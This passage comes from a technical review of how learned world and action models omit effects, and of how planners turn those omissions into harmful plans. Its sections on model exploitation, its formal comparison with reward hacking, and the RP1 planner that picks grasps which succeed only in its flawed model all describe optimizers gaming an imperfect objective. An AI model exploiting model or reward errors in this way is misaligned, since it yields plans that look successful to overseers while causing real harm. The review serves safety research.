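$$\text{normalized excess violations} = \frac{v - v_{\text{oracle}}}{v_{\text{no model}} - v_{\text{oracle}}}$$

A score of 0 means that a planner is as safe as the oracle, which uses the true equations without the noise. A score of 1 means that it is as unsafe as the no-model planner, which predicts that actions change nothing. The oracle broke the limit in 3.7% to 16% of episodes, depending on the system, and the no-model planner did so in 27% to 39%.

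The "factored" model has a small network for each observed variable and learns which other variables influence it. The "latent" model does the same with compressed variables. The other three are general-purpose networks that take in the whole state and the action together. For the latent and general-purpose models, Madapathi also tried a correction in which the planner set the chosen variable to its new value, so the network didn't have to predict that part.

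| Normalized excess violations | 10 variables, action sets one | 10 variables, action sets two | 20 variables, action sets one | 20 variables, action sets two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factored | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Factored, given the true causal links | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Latent | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Latent, corrected | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
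| Variational autoencoder, corrected | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Dreamer-style | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Dreamer-style, corrected | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Small transformer | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Small transformer, corrected | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Every planner performed much worse than the oracle, including the one given the true causal links, so missing links can't explain all the remaining violations. Madapathi attributes them to inexact equations learned from noisy data and to noise in the starting state, and adds that the planner might do better if it estimated its own uncertainty.

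The factored model's lead is clearest for actions that set two variables at once, which never occurred in training. On the 10-variable systems, it was safer than each general-purpose model in at least 13 of 15 paired runs. For single-variable actions on those systems, its lead over the best general-purpose model (0.25 against 0.31) is within the noise. The conditions also favored the factored model, because the models could observe every variable and the true equations had the same form as its own.

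On the 10-variable systems, the latent model had well over twice the excess violations of the factored model, which would have been hard to predict from their similar one-step prediction errors of 0.033 and 0.030. The latent model treated an action on the third variable as an action on its third latent number, but nothing in training made the two correspond. It still learned to reproduce the recorded transitions, but it simulated new actions incorrectly.

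The latent model also got worse with more data. On three of the 10-variable systems, its score for single-variable actions worsened from 0.41 with 500 training steps to 0.59 with 10,000. A training penalty on causal links, another form of the preference for small models, probably caused this. Without the penalty, the score improved from 0.39 to 0.15 over the same range. The factored model, which had the right variables, did better with the penalty than without it.

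An earlier version of the paper reported a 36-fold safety improvement over a transformer, with violation rates of 0.5% for its model and 18.0% for the transformer. Madapathi has withdrawn that claim. In every run, the penalties had removed all the causal links from the earlier model. Its prediction for each variable therefore depended only on the action, and it omitted every indirect effect. The earlier version reported eight wrong links and misread this as a sign of precise learning, when the true system had eight links and the model had missed all of them.

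A model could pass the old safety test without predicting any indirect effects, because each candidate action set either the safety variable or the goal variable directly. The test's unsafe values also lay outside the range used in training, which put the transformer at a disadvantage. When Madapathi moved them inside that range, the transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%.

### Action models written by language models

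A language model can write an action model from a description, without any trajectories, but it has to infer whatever the description leaves out. *TEXT2WORLD* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 language models on 101 planning domains. Each description listed the available facts and explained each action in one line, such as moving the robot from one place to another. The language models had to work out the preconditions and effects. Because the descriptions supplied the facts, the models could have expressed any effects they left out.

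The best of them, DeepSeek-R1, reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 57.6% for preconditions and 58.8% for effects. With up to three attempts to correct syntax errors, the scores rose to 65.0% and 67.3%. Files with invalid syntax appear to count as zero in these averages. If so, DeepSeek-R1's effect score among its valid files was about 81% at first and about 76% after the corrections, so fixing the syntax produced more usable files but didn't make the effects in them more complete.

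Hu and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet two worked examples and checked its output by hand. Of 101 action models, 24 were correct, 12 had syntax errors and 65 had semantic errors. They counted 91 semantic errors and classified 58% as incomplete modelling and 18% as superfluous preconditions or effects.

Longer descriptions that spelled out the preconditions and effects helped, but GPT-4o's effect score rose only from 56.7% to 65.2%, with syntax corrections in both cases. Some of the longer descriptions may be incomplete. In the paper's example, unlocking a door should make the place behind it both unlocked and open, but the long description gives only the first effect. The robot in that domain can enter only open places, so a language model that followed the description exactly would produce an action model in which unlocking a door never allows the robot to enter the place behind it.

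Hu and colleagues then tested whether a language model could spot errors of meaning in generated action models. Its accuracy was 55.0%, close to guessing, and it missed 55% of the faulty action models. This is a reason for caution about methods that use language models to repair planning models, although the language models in this study are now old.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer language models on a harder task. The models also had to choose the vocabulary, including who takes part, which states exist and what each participant can do. Their output usually had to be a partially observable stochastic game, in which several players act, each may see only part of the situation, and chance can affect the outcome. The study covers 410 outputs for games, open-ended situations and situations that depend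 on local culture.

Djaffal and colleagues had written reference models for nine games. The language models produced 135 game models, of which 134 ran and passed a consistency check, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. The mean structural F1 was 0.366. The table gives precision and coverage (the study's term for recall).

| Language model | Games: coverage | Games: precision | Open-ended: coverage | Open-ended: precision |
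|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.86 |

In the games, every language model had lower precision than coverage, and Djaffal and colleagues conclude that the main error is added structure. In one game, Claude Opus 5 added bid amounts that the instructions had ruled out and produced 101 states. But coverage was also low, with between 44% and 69% of the reference structure having no match in the generated models. Not all of that is a real omission, because splitting one state into two also lowers the score, and some games can reasonably be modelled in several ways.

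In the open-ended situations, which use a different scoring method, four of the five language models mostly omitted structure. Only one of the 11 valid models that GPT-5.6 Sol generated gave any player a choice of actions, and only one included chance. None of the eight valid models that Llama generated went beyond a single step, so they could not represent delayed effects. Depending on the situation, the generated models contained on average only 30% to 77% of the required number of participants, and a missing participant affects a planner much as a missing variable does.

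An effect can also be present in one output and missing from the next. Djaffal and colleagues sent each game prompt three times with the randomness setting at zero. Only 4 of the 45 combinations of language model and game matched the reference all three times. All 135 game models passed an automatic checklist of expected content, so the checklist would not have revealed these differences. Djaffal and colleagues didn't test how the errors affect planning.

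### Language models that predict outcomes directly

An agent can also skip the action model and ask a language model what will happen. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVWORLDBENCH*, tested such predictions in Freeciv, an open-source strategy game. They saved a game, made one change, such as adding money to a treasury or altering one civilization's attitude to another, and let the game continue both with and without the change. The difference is the real effect $d$, which they compared with the predicted effect $\hat{d}$:

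$$\text{capture} = 1 - \frac{\sum |\hat{d} - d|}{\sum |d|}$$

A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting no effect scores 0. If a change adds 10 gold and the language model predicts 25, the score is 1 − 15/10 = −0.5.

In the main test, all eleven language models scored below zero, from −0.08 for Claude Opus 5 to −0.65 for gpt-oss-120b. Ten of them were better than chance at predicting whether a quantity would rise or fall, but they often got the size of the change wrong. Depending on the language model, 17% to 35% of the predictions with the right direction were more than twice the real effect. Other predictions were too small, so scaling every prediction down would not solve the problem.

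Li and colleagues also included placebo changes, which have little or no relevant effect. Most of the language models changed their forecasts about as much for a placebo as for a real change. When GPT-5.6 Sol received a manual of the game's rules and regularities, along with tools, its capture score rose from −0.60 to 0.13 and it reacted far less to placebos than to real changes.

The capture score alone is a poor guide to safety. A forecaster that always predicts no effect beats all eleven language models on this score, yet a planner using it would never reject an action for its side effects. An exaggerated prediction might make the planner reject a harmful action, but if the language model predicts similar harm from a placebo, the planner will reject harmless actions too.

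Effects are harder to predict when they depend on what other people do. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this using records of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and carry them out together, and of Polymarket, where people trade on future events. It compared predictions based on everyone's actions with predictions based only on the agent's own.

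In Diplomacy, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on game records predicted the whole next board correctly 65.1% of the time when given every player's orders, but 20.8% when given only the agent's. In the phases where units move and fight, its accuracy with only the agent's orders was 1.8%. Carrying out those orders and leaving everyone else's pieces in place did about as well, at 1.9%.

Scoring individual pieces hides most of this failure. Qwen3-8B scored 84.3% by that measure without the other players' orders, but predicting no change to the board scored 81.5%. Errors also build up when the model predicts from its own predictions. After five steps, it scored 55.4% on individual pieces, compared with 86.5% when it received the true board before each step.

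Ni and colleagues then replaced the agent's orders and used the game's rules to work out what would have happened. In some cases the new orders led to the same board as the original orders. The table shows how often each language model wrongly predicted a different board.

| Language model | Only the agent's orders known | All orders known |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 46% | 90% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 40% | 83% |
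| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on game records | 52% | 33% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on game records | 60% | 29% |

The extra information helped the trained models but made the two GPT-6 models, which had no such training, predict even more changes that didn't happen. On Polymarket, by contrast, language models without special training were too confident that prices would stay the same, and the error grew as they predicted further ahead. Whether a language model misses changes or invents them can therefore depend on the setting, so test results from one setting may not apply to another. In Diplomacy, the errors also affected planning. Without the other players' orders, most of the language models predicted that plans would succeed more often than they did in the real game.

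### Accurate predictions that the agent doesn't use

An agent can also miss an effect that its world model predicts correctly. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine vision-language models (language models that also take images) the option of simulating an action before taking it. The agents had to cross a frozen lake, navigate rooms, move objects with a robot arm or push boxes to marked places. For these tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so it omitted no effects.

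Access to the simulator lowered the average success rate for six agents, raised it for two and left it unchanged for one. GPT-4o's rate fell from 40% to 36%, while GPT-5's rose from 47% to 48%. GPT-5 used the simulator in only 21% of cases. Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly all of them, but its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. Forcing agents to simulate before acting made the results worse.

Qian and colleagues found that agents often repeated the same actions or kept making new plans without making progress. Calling the simulator more often was associated with lower success, though this may be partly because agents called it more when they were already stuck. On a separate set of visual questions, agents tended to use a less accurate video generator to confirm a guess. If the guess was wrong, the generator could still produce a plausible scene that matched it. Qian and colleagues recommend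 simulating several possibilities and comparing the results.

In Guan and colleagues' tests of four office agents, each agent proposed several actions, the world model predicted a screenshot for each, and the agent chose an action. This raised all four agents' task scores, by 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points. When the agents were also given the written description of each change, two of them did worse than with no world model. Guan and colleagues suggest that the description and the screenshot sometimes contradicted each other, or that the errors in the two added up.

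## How planning turns an omission into a harmful plan

An omission in an action model causes harm only when a planner chooses a plan that relies on it and an agent executes the plan. A missing precondition usually makes the plan fail, so the agent notices the omission. A missing effect is easier to overlook because the plan can still reach its goal.

### Errors that stop a plan and errors that don't

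Suppose the warehouse robot's model omits the requirement that a door be unlocked before the robot drives through it. The planner sends the robot to a locked door, where it stops and its software reports a failed action. This delays the robot, but nothing in the warehouse has changed and someone knows about the problem. The dangerous exceptions are actions the robot can carry out even though a requirement isn't met, such as placing a heavy pallet on a weak floor, which then breaks.

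Now suppose the model omits the effect blocked(door). During a plan, the robot can check that each action finishes, that the next action's preconditions hold, and that the goal holds at the end. Storing a pallet beside the door finishes normally, and the other two checks reveal the blocked door only if a later step uses the door or the goal mentions it. If the robot has ten pallets to store and never needs the door, every check passes and the log records a success.

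A stricter check compares everything the robot observes after an action with everything the model predicted. The check reveals the blocked door if the vocabulary has a symbol for a blocked door and a sensor records it. It also raises an alarm whenever a worker moves a box, because the model leaves out other people's actions too. Even a correct alarm comes after the pallet is in front of the door.

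### What replanning can undo

Many agents replan before they finish a plan. In model predictive control, the agent plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first action, observes the result and plans again. If the goal includes keeping the door unobstructed and the robot sees that its pallet has blocked it, the next plan can start by moving the pallet away.

Replanning works if the robot can observe the harm and undo it in time. If the pallet has crushed a power cable, no later plan can restore it. If a fire breaks out while the exit is blocked, a plan to clear the exit in ten minutes comes too late. And if the vocabulary has no symbol for a blocked door, each new observation matches the prediction, so the robot doesn't change its plan. Replanning shortens the time an agent spends following a wrong prediction, but the agent still takes its first action relying only on the model.

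Replanning can also repeat the mistake. Once the robot has picked the pallet up again, it is back in its original situation with the same model, so the shortest plan is still to put the pallet beside the door. Unless the robot corrects the model or at least remembers the failure, it can keep storing and removing the same pallet indefinitely.

### Why planners find the omission

Suppose ten plans would store the pallet. Nine use spaces deep in the warehouse, and the shortest uses the space beside the door. The model omits the fact that a pallet in that space blocks the door. With this model, a robot that picked one of the ten plans at random would block the door 10% of the time, while a planner that picks the shortest plan would block it every time.

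The result depends on the harmful plan having the lowest cost. If the omission were unrelated to cost, the harmful plan would have the lowest cost in only one case out of ten, and minimizing cost would be no worse than choosing at random. But avoiding harm often raises a plan's cost, in this case by requiring a longer drive. With the true model, the planner chooses the longer drive because the short plan fails, but when the effect is missing, the longer drive seems to add cost without any benefit.

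Planners also favor false shortcuts. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes a maze where one predicted route reaches the goal in three steps instead of seven by passing through a wall. A planner looking for the shortest route will choose it.

Pessimistic errors seldom get into plans. If the model wrongly predicts that a harmless space blocks the door, the planner avoids that space. Even if the model contains as many pessimistic errors as optimistic ones, the chosen plans contain mostly optimistic ones. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this tendency as one way a prediction error becomes an unsafe decision.

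The risk of choosing a harmful plan grows as the planner considers more candidates. Suppose each candidate independently has a 1% chance of relying on a harmful omission, and any plan that does so looks better than every plan that doesn't. The chance that the planner picks a harmful plan from $n$ candidates is then $1 - 0.99^n$, which is about 10% for 10 candidates, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500.

Even random errors have some of this effect. If ten plans are equally fast and the model's time estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one minute, the plan that looks fastest will on average take 1.5 minutes longer than predicted. With 1,000 plans, the average underestimate is 3.2 minutes. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

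### Model exploitation as a reversed ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition of model exploitation and asks when it is avoidable. Let $J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ under transition model $\mathcal{T}$, with each reward counting for a little less the later it comes. Two transition models $\mathcal{T}$ and $\mathcal{T}'$ are exploitable if the set of available policies contains a pair $\pi, \pi'$ for which

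$$J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi') > J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi)$$

If $\mathcal{T}$ is the real environment and $\mathcal{T}'$ the learned model, this means that the model assigns a higher value to the policy that is worse in the real environment. In the earlier example with rewards, storing the pallet beside the door had a true value of −90 but a value of 9 in the model. Suppose that a space deeper in the warehouse is worth 8 in both. The model then ranks the space beside the door above the deeper one, although the deeper one is truly better.

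A model is trivial if it gives every policy the same value, and two models are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. The paper excludes both cases as uninteresting. Its main results concern every other pair of models and depend on which policies are available.

If the agent can use any non-stationary policy, meaning one whose action probabilities can change over time, every such pair of models is exploitable. The proof uses mixtures of policies, whose value under either model is a weighted average of the values of the policies in them. Suppose two models order the policies differently but do not reverse the order of any two policies. Then some two policies must have equal value under one model and different values under the other. Mixing a little of a good policy into the lower-valued one and a little of a bad policy into the higher-valued one breaks the tie in the opposite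 direction to the other model's ranking, which produces a reversed pair.

Stationary policies, which use the same action probabilities in a given state at every time step, need a different proof because their value is not a linear function of those probabilities. The result covers any set of stationary policies that contains an open subset. Roughly, the set must include some policy that gives every action a positive probability, and all sufficiently small variations of it. At each policy, the proof compares the directions in which the two models' values increase. If a small change raises the value in one model and lowers it in the other, the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. If there is no such pair, both values must increase in the same direction throughout the open subset. Because the values are ratios of polynomials, this agreement extends to all policies, and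 the two models are equivalent.

The theorem still applies if an engineer considers only good policies, because it covers the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best value. It also covers nearly deterministic policies.

### How this differs from reward hacking

The definition follows one that Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022 for reward hacking, in which two reward functions, rather than two transition models, rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. Any case of model exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking by keeping the true transition model and constructing a wrong reward function that reverses the ranking of the same pair. Some cases of reward hacking, however, can't be rewritten as model exploitation. If rewards depend only on the action taken, and each of two policies always takes the same action, the transition model doesn't affect either policy's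 total reward, so only a wrong reward function can reverse their ranking.

The two problems also differ when the agent chooses from a finite list of policies. For reward hacking, a mild condition guarantees that some imperfect but useful reward function doesn't reverse the ranking of any two policies on the list. There is no such guarantee for transition models.

The counterexample behind this negative result is less worrying than it sounds. It has two states and three policies, with rewards chosen so that every possible transition model ranks the policies in the same order. There is therefore no imperfect model with a different ranking to call safe, but there is no exploitation either. The inevitability result therefore doesn't cover a planner that compares a finite list of plans. Whether such a planner's model reverses the order of two plans depends on the model and the plans.

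### How far ahead a wrong model can plan

The paper also defines a weaker property that ignores tiny reversals, since these matter little. Two models are $\varepsilon$-exploitable if they rank two policies in opposite orders and the policies' values differ by more than $\varepsilon$ under each model. The question is then how far ahead an agent can plan before reversals of this size become possible.

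The answer depends on the model's largest error. For each state and action, take the total variation distance between the two predictions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of next states. Let $\delta$ be the largest such distance over all states and actions. Suppose each reward is between 0 and 1 and is discounted by a factor $\gamma$ at each step. The effective horizon is $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is also the largest possible total discounted reward.

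The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002, limits how much a policy's value can differ between two models. In the tight form that Lobel and Parr proved in 2024, the limit is

$$B = h - \frac{h}{1 + (h-1)\delta}$$

We can derive $B$ by considering runs of the policy in both models at once. At each step, the two runs can stay in the same state with probability at least $1-\delta$. They are therefore still in the same state after $t$ steps with probability at least $(1-\delta)^t$, so the expected rewards then differ by at most $1-(1-\delta)^t$. Summing these bounds, each multiplied by $\gamma^t$, gives $B$.

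If two models are $\varepsilon$-exploitable, at least one of the two policies must have values that differ by more than $\varepsilon$ between the models. This is impossible if $B \le \varepsilon$. Solving $B = \varepsilon$ for $h$ gives the longest effective horizon at which this still holds, known as the safe horizon:

$$H = \frac{1+\varepsilon}{2} + \sqrt{\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}}$$

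Up to this effective horizon, no pair of policies is $\varepsilon$-exploitable. For $\varepsilon = 1$, the most an agent can earn in one step, the formula simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$:

| Largest error in any one-step prediction ($\delta$) | Safe horizon for $\varepsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 101 steps |
| 1% | 11 steps |
| 25% | 3 steps |
| 100% | 2 steps |

Planning about ten times as far ahead requires a model about a hundred times as accurate. The paper's rougher rule, which scales the same way, is that an effective horizon below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$ is always safe.

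A missing effect belongs in the last row. If storing a pallet always blocks the door and the model always predicts a clear door, the predicted outcome never matches the real one, so $\delta = 1$. Because $\delta$ measures the worst prediction, not the average, it is 1 even if the model is right about every other state and action. At an effective horizon of 10, the lemma then allows a policy's value in the model to differ from its real value by as much as 9 out of a possible 10, which is almost no guarantee. The formula is useful for models that are slightly wrong everywhere, but a model with a missing effect is usually completely wrong in a few places.

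The theorem doesn't apply when a model is missing a variable, because both transition models must use the same finite set of states. A model without a symbol for blocked doors has fewer states than the real warehouse.

### What a reversed ranking says about harm

The theorem shows that a reversed pair exists, not that a planner will choose the wrong policy from it. If two routes through the warehouse take almost the same time, an error of half a second can reverse their ranking, but this would hardly matter. The planner may also choose a third policy that is the best one. The paper acknowledges that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety.

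Its four worked examples show how loosely the size of a model's error is connected to the size of a reversal. Each compares two models of a three-state environment at an effective horizon of 10:

| Relationship between the models | Largest one-step error ($\delta$) | Largest reversal | Limit from the lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| One is trivial | 0.40 | 0 | 7.83 |
| Same ranking | 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 |
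| Exploitable | 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 |
| Exploitable | 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 |

The pair with the largest error has a much smaller reversal than the pair below it. A computer search through random models found both exploitable pairs, so these examples are only illustrations.

The size of a reversal can also understate the harm, because the definition uses the smaller of two differences in value, the model's and the true one. In the warehouse, the model values the space beside the door one point higher than the alternative, 9 to 8, but its true value is 98 points lower. The reversal's size is therefore at most one point, yet a planner that picks the higher number loses 98. The safe horizon gives better protection, because within it a policy's value differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between the models, so choosing the policy the model ranks highest can lose at most $2\varepsilon$.

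A planner can cause harm even without any reversal in how its model ranks policies. If the reward counts only stored pallets, a value-equivalent model that leaves out the door is unexploitable because it ranks every policy correctly, but a planner using it can still block the fire exit. Exploitation in this sense means losing reward, so it reflects harm only to the extent that the reward includes that harm.

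### Planners that did and didn't exploit their models

Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, found a clear case in a simulated robot arm that has to pick up a cube and move it to a marked position using only camera images. Their planner, RP1, is a neural network that improves a sequence of actions in eight rounds. In each round, the world model predicts where the current plan leads, a second network estimates how far that is from the goal, and RP1 changes the plan. They trained RP1 to make the predicted outcome as good as possible while keeping the world model fixed, so training could find plans that work only in the model.

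Sommer and Schilling examined RP1's failures and found that LeWorldModel, one of the two world models they used, predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the gripper had missed it. In action-model terms, the effect "the arm holds the cube" lacked its condition, that the gripper closes around the cube. RP1 could therefore choose a careless grasp, because the world model predicted that it would succeed. The arm makes 25 small movements before RP1 plans again, so it can carry out the movements for transporting a cube that it isn't holding.

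They then let the trained planners act in the simulated environment and recorded 3,600 episodes. They mixed these equally with the original data and retrained the world model and RP1. The table shows the results for goals 25 movements away. Doing nothing succeeds in 56% of these tasks, so the adjusted score measures how much of the remaining 44% the planner achieved.

| World model | Success before | Success after | Adjusted score before | Adjusted score after |
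|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 92.7% | 95.0% | 83.4 | 88.6 |
| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% | 66.6 | 84.8 |

After retraining, failures fell by about a third with LeWorldModel and by more than half with PLDM. Each result comes from whichever of two retraining rounds did better in validation. For PLDM this was the second round, which scored 90.3% against 83.3% for the first, so one round may not be enough. Sommer and Schilling report far fewer false grasps with LeWorldModel but give no count, and they say retraining reduces exploitation without eliminating it.

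Retraining had a good chance of working here because a missed grasp is easy to see and makes the task fail. If the arm had moved the cube correctly but scratched the table, the episode would have counted as a success, and nobody inspecting the failures would have seen the scratch.

RP1 still did much better than the other planners before any retraining. With LeWorldModel and the same estimate of distance to the goal, RP1 succeeded in 92.7% of the tasks, compared with 80.0% for a standard method that tests 9,000 predicted trajectories per decision. Optimizing harder against an imperfect model can improve real performance overall while also causing some failures.

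Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, checked whether their planner exploits errors in its world model and found little sign of it. The planner takes five action sequences from a trained policy, adjusts each once to increase the predicted reward, carries out the first action of the best one and plans again. They tested a version built on the Dreamer world model on Acrobot Swingup, a task in which the agent swings a two-part pendulum upright. The differences between predicted and actual returns were small across three training runs with ten test episodes each. This version had no penalty for uncertain predictions, so such a penalty can't explain the result.

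Spieler and Behnke suggest that the short planning horizon and constant replanning prevented exploitation. The planner also searches very little. It makes 75 one-step predictions per decision, while an older planner in the same comparison makes 120,000, and it stays close to a policy that already works. The agent also used the planner during training, so the world model learned from the results of the planner's choices.

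One task is not much evidence, and the results from another task in the same paper were less reassuring. In Dog Run, where a simulated dog has 38 controls, a related agent, TD-MPC2, overestimated the value of its behaviour early in training and underestimated it by the end. In other tests, planning further ahead sometimes reduced performance, and Spieler and Behnke think inaccurate predictions may be the cause.

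### The Cruise robotaxi

On October 2, 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite this as a serious consequence of model exploitation, saying the car failed to model the person trapped beneath it, but the investigations point mainly to a different fault.

Cruise (2024) filed a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel with the California Public Utilities Commission. It deals with what the company told regulators and leaves the safety of the cars to engineers. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined it with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent to reconstruct the events:

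| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The car's predicted paths for the pedestrian and a human-driven Nissan are consistent with a collision, but its software doesn't consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −2.0 | The car loses track of her, then detects her only intermittently |
| −0.8 | She enters the car's lane; braking now would avoid hitting her |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph and wrongly registers a side impact |
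| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body resists the movement |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The car dragged the person because its state estimate was wrong. Cruise said that the car classified the collision as a side impact and then pulled forward. After a side impact, the person would have been beside or behind the car, and pulling over would have been reasonable. Even a perfect action model, which included the conditional effect that moving the car injures anyone underneath it, would have predicted no injury, because the car's state estimate did not include a person underneath. Wang and colleagues separate errors of state and memory from errors of prediction for this reason. In their hypothetical example, a robot loses track of a hidden obstacle,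 predicts a clear path and drives into the obstacle.

The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that the car had in essence lost its record of both the pedestrian and the fact that it had just run over someone.

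Earlier, the software had predicted separate paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian without considering that the two might collide. This is closer to a missing effect, although the collision was an effect of other people's actions rather than the car's own. Accounts differ on how much the omission mattered. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident. Koopman quotes Exponent as also saying that the car's failure to anticipate the pedestrian entering its lane contributed to the accident.

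The decision to move had a separate fault that resembles a missing precondition. A twentieth of a second after stopping, the car started to pull over, before remote staff had connected to it. Koopman argues that after probably hitting a pedestrian and losing track of her, the car should have needed their approval to move. This rule would have helped even though the state estimate was wrong, because it depends on the car's recent history rather than on detecting a person underneath.

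Model exploitation, in which a planner or training process selects a behaviour because the model overrates it, describes these events poorly. According to Koopman, the car pulled over because its designers had set it to do so after a collision, to reach a safer position. A map error also contributed to the decision to move.

Feedback did limit the harm. The car might have continued for up to 100 feet, but it stopped after about 20 because the spinning wheel meant it was no longer moving as expected. It still had not recognized that there was a person underneath.

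## Conservative models that allow only what the data support

A missing effect can't make a plan unsafe if the model forbids the action wherever that effect would make a difference. Safe Action Model (SAM) learning is a family of algorithms that build such models without identifying which effects are missing. Stern and Juba designed the first of them for agents that can't risk a failed action or can't replan after one, such as tiny robots delivering a drug inside a patient's body.

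### How SAM learns

The version by Juba and colleagues learns actions with parameters. It works with literals, which are facts or their negations, so "the door is blocked" and "the door is not blocked" are two literals. For each action in the records, SAM takes these steps:

1. List every literal about the action's parameters as a precondition, and list no effects.
2. Go through the recorded uses of the action, and delete each precondition that was false just before a use.
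3. Add as an effect each literal that was false before a use and true after it.

After the first step, the action requires every fact and its negation, so no state allows it. The first record removes one literal from each pair. Later records can only delete more preconditions or add more effects. An action that never appears in the records isn't in the model, so the planner can't use it.

Since a log of successes can't show which facts are required, SAM requires every fact that the log hasn't shown to be unnecessary.

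### Why the missing effects do no harm

A safe model allows only possible actions and predicts their results exactly. The proof that SAM's models have this property starts from two relations between the learned model $M$ and the real model $M^*$:

$$\mathrm{pre}_{M^*}(a) \subseteq \mathrm{pre}_M(a) \qquad \mathrm{eff}_M(a) \subseteq \mathrm{eff}_{M^*}(a)$$

Both relations hold at the start, when $M$ lists every possible precondition and no effects. Deleting a precondition preserves the first relation, because a literal that was false before a successful use of the action can't be a real precondition. Adding an effect preserves the second, because in STRIPS a literal becomes true during an action only if it is one of the action's effects.

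The first relation means that whenever all of $M$'s preconditions hold, the real ones hold too, so the action is possible. We still need to show that $M$ predicts the right state. All of its listed effects are real, so its prediction could be wrong only if $M$ lacks a real effect $\ell$.

Since $\ell$ is a real effect, it was true after every recorded use. If it had been false before any of them, SAM would have listed it as an effect. It was therefore true before every recorded use, so SAM never deleted it from the preconditions, and $M$ allows the action only where $\ell$ is already true. None of the listed effects makes $\ell$ false, because they are all real and an action can't make the same fact both true and false. $M$ therefore correctly predicts that $\ell$ stays true.

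A SAM model can thus lack real effects and still predict correctly, because each missing effect leaves behind a precondition that makes it irrelevant. For the action store(pallet, door), the result depends on what the door was like in the records:

| Door before the recorded uses | Precondition that remains | Effect learned | What the model allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always blocked | The door is blocked | None | Storing only by blocked doors |
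| Always clear | The door is clear | The door becomes blocked | Storing only by clear doors |
| Sometimes blocked, sometimes clear | None about the door | The door becomes blocked | Storing by any door |
| No symbol for a blocked door | None about blocking | None | Storing by any door, with no prediction about blocking |

In the last row, the vocabulary has no literal that could serve as a precondition, so the protection is gone.

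In *Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning*, Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues (2026) found a case like the one in the first row, using a Minecraft crafting task. Crafting sticks adds four to the player's supply, but in training the player always had none beforehand, so the learner inferred that crafting sets the supply to four. This did no harm in the safe model, which still required an empty supply. A second, more permissive model had the same wrong effect without that precondition. If the player already has two sticks, that model predicts four after crafting instead of six.

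### How many records a useful model needs

SAM's models are safe however few records there are. More records make the models more useful, and Juba and colleagues calculate how many are enough. Suppose that the recorded trajectories and the new problems come from the same distribution. To solve all but a share $\varepsilon$ of the new problems, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

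$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(2\ln 3 \sum_{F,A}\prod_{t}\mathrm{arity}(A,t)^{\mathrm{arity}(F,t)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

trajectories. The sum runs over every fact $F$ and action $A$, and $\mathrm{arity}(A,t)$ is the number of $A$'s parameters that have type $t$. Each product is the number of ways to fill in the fact with the action's parameters.

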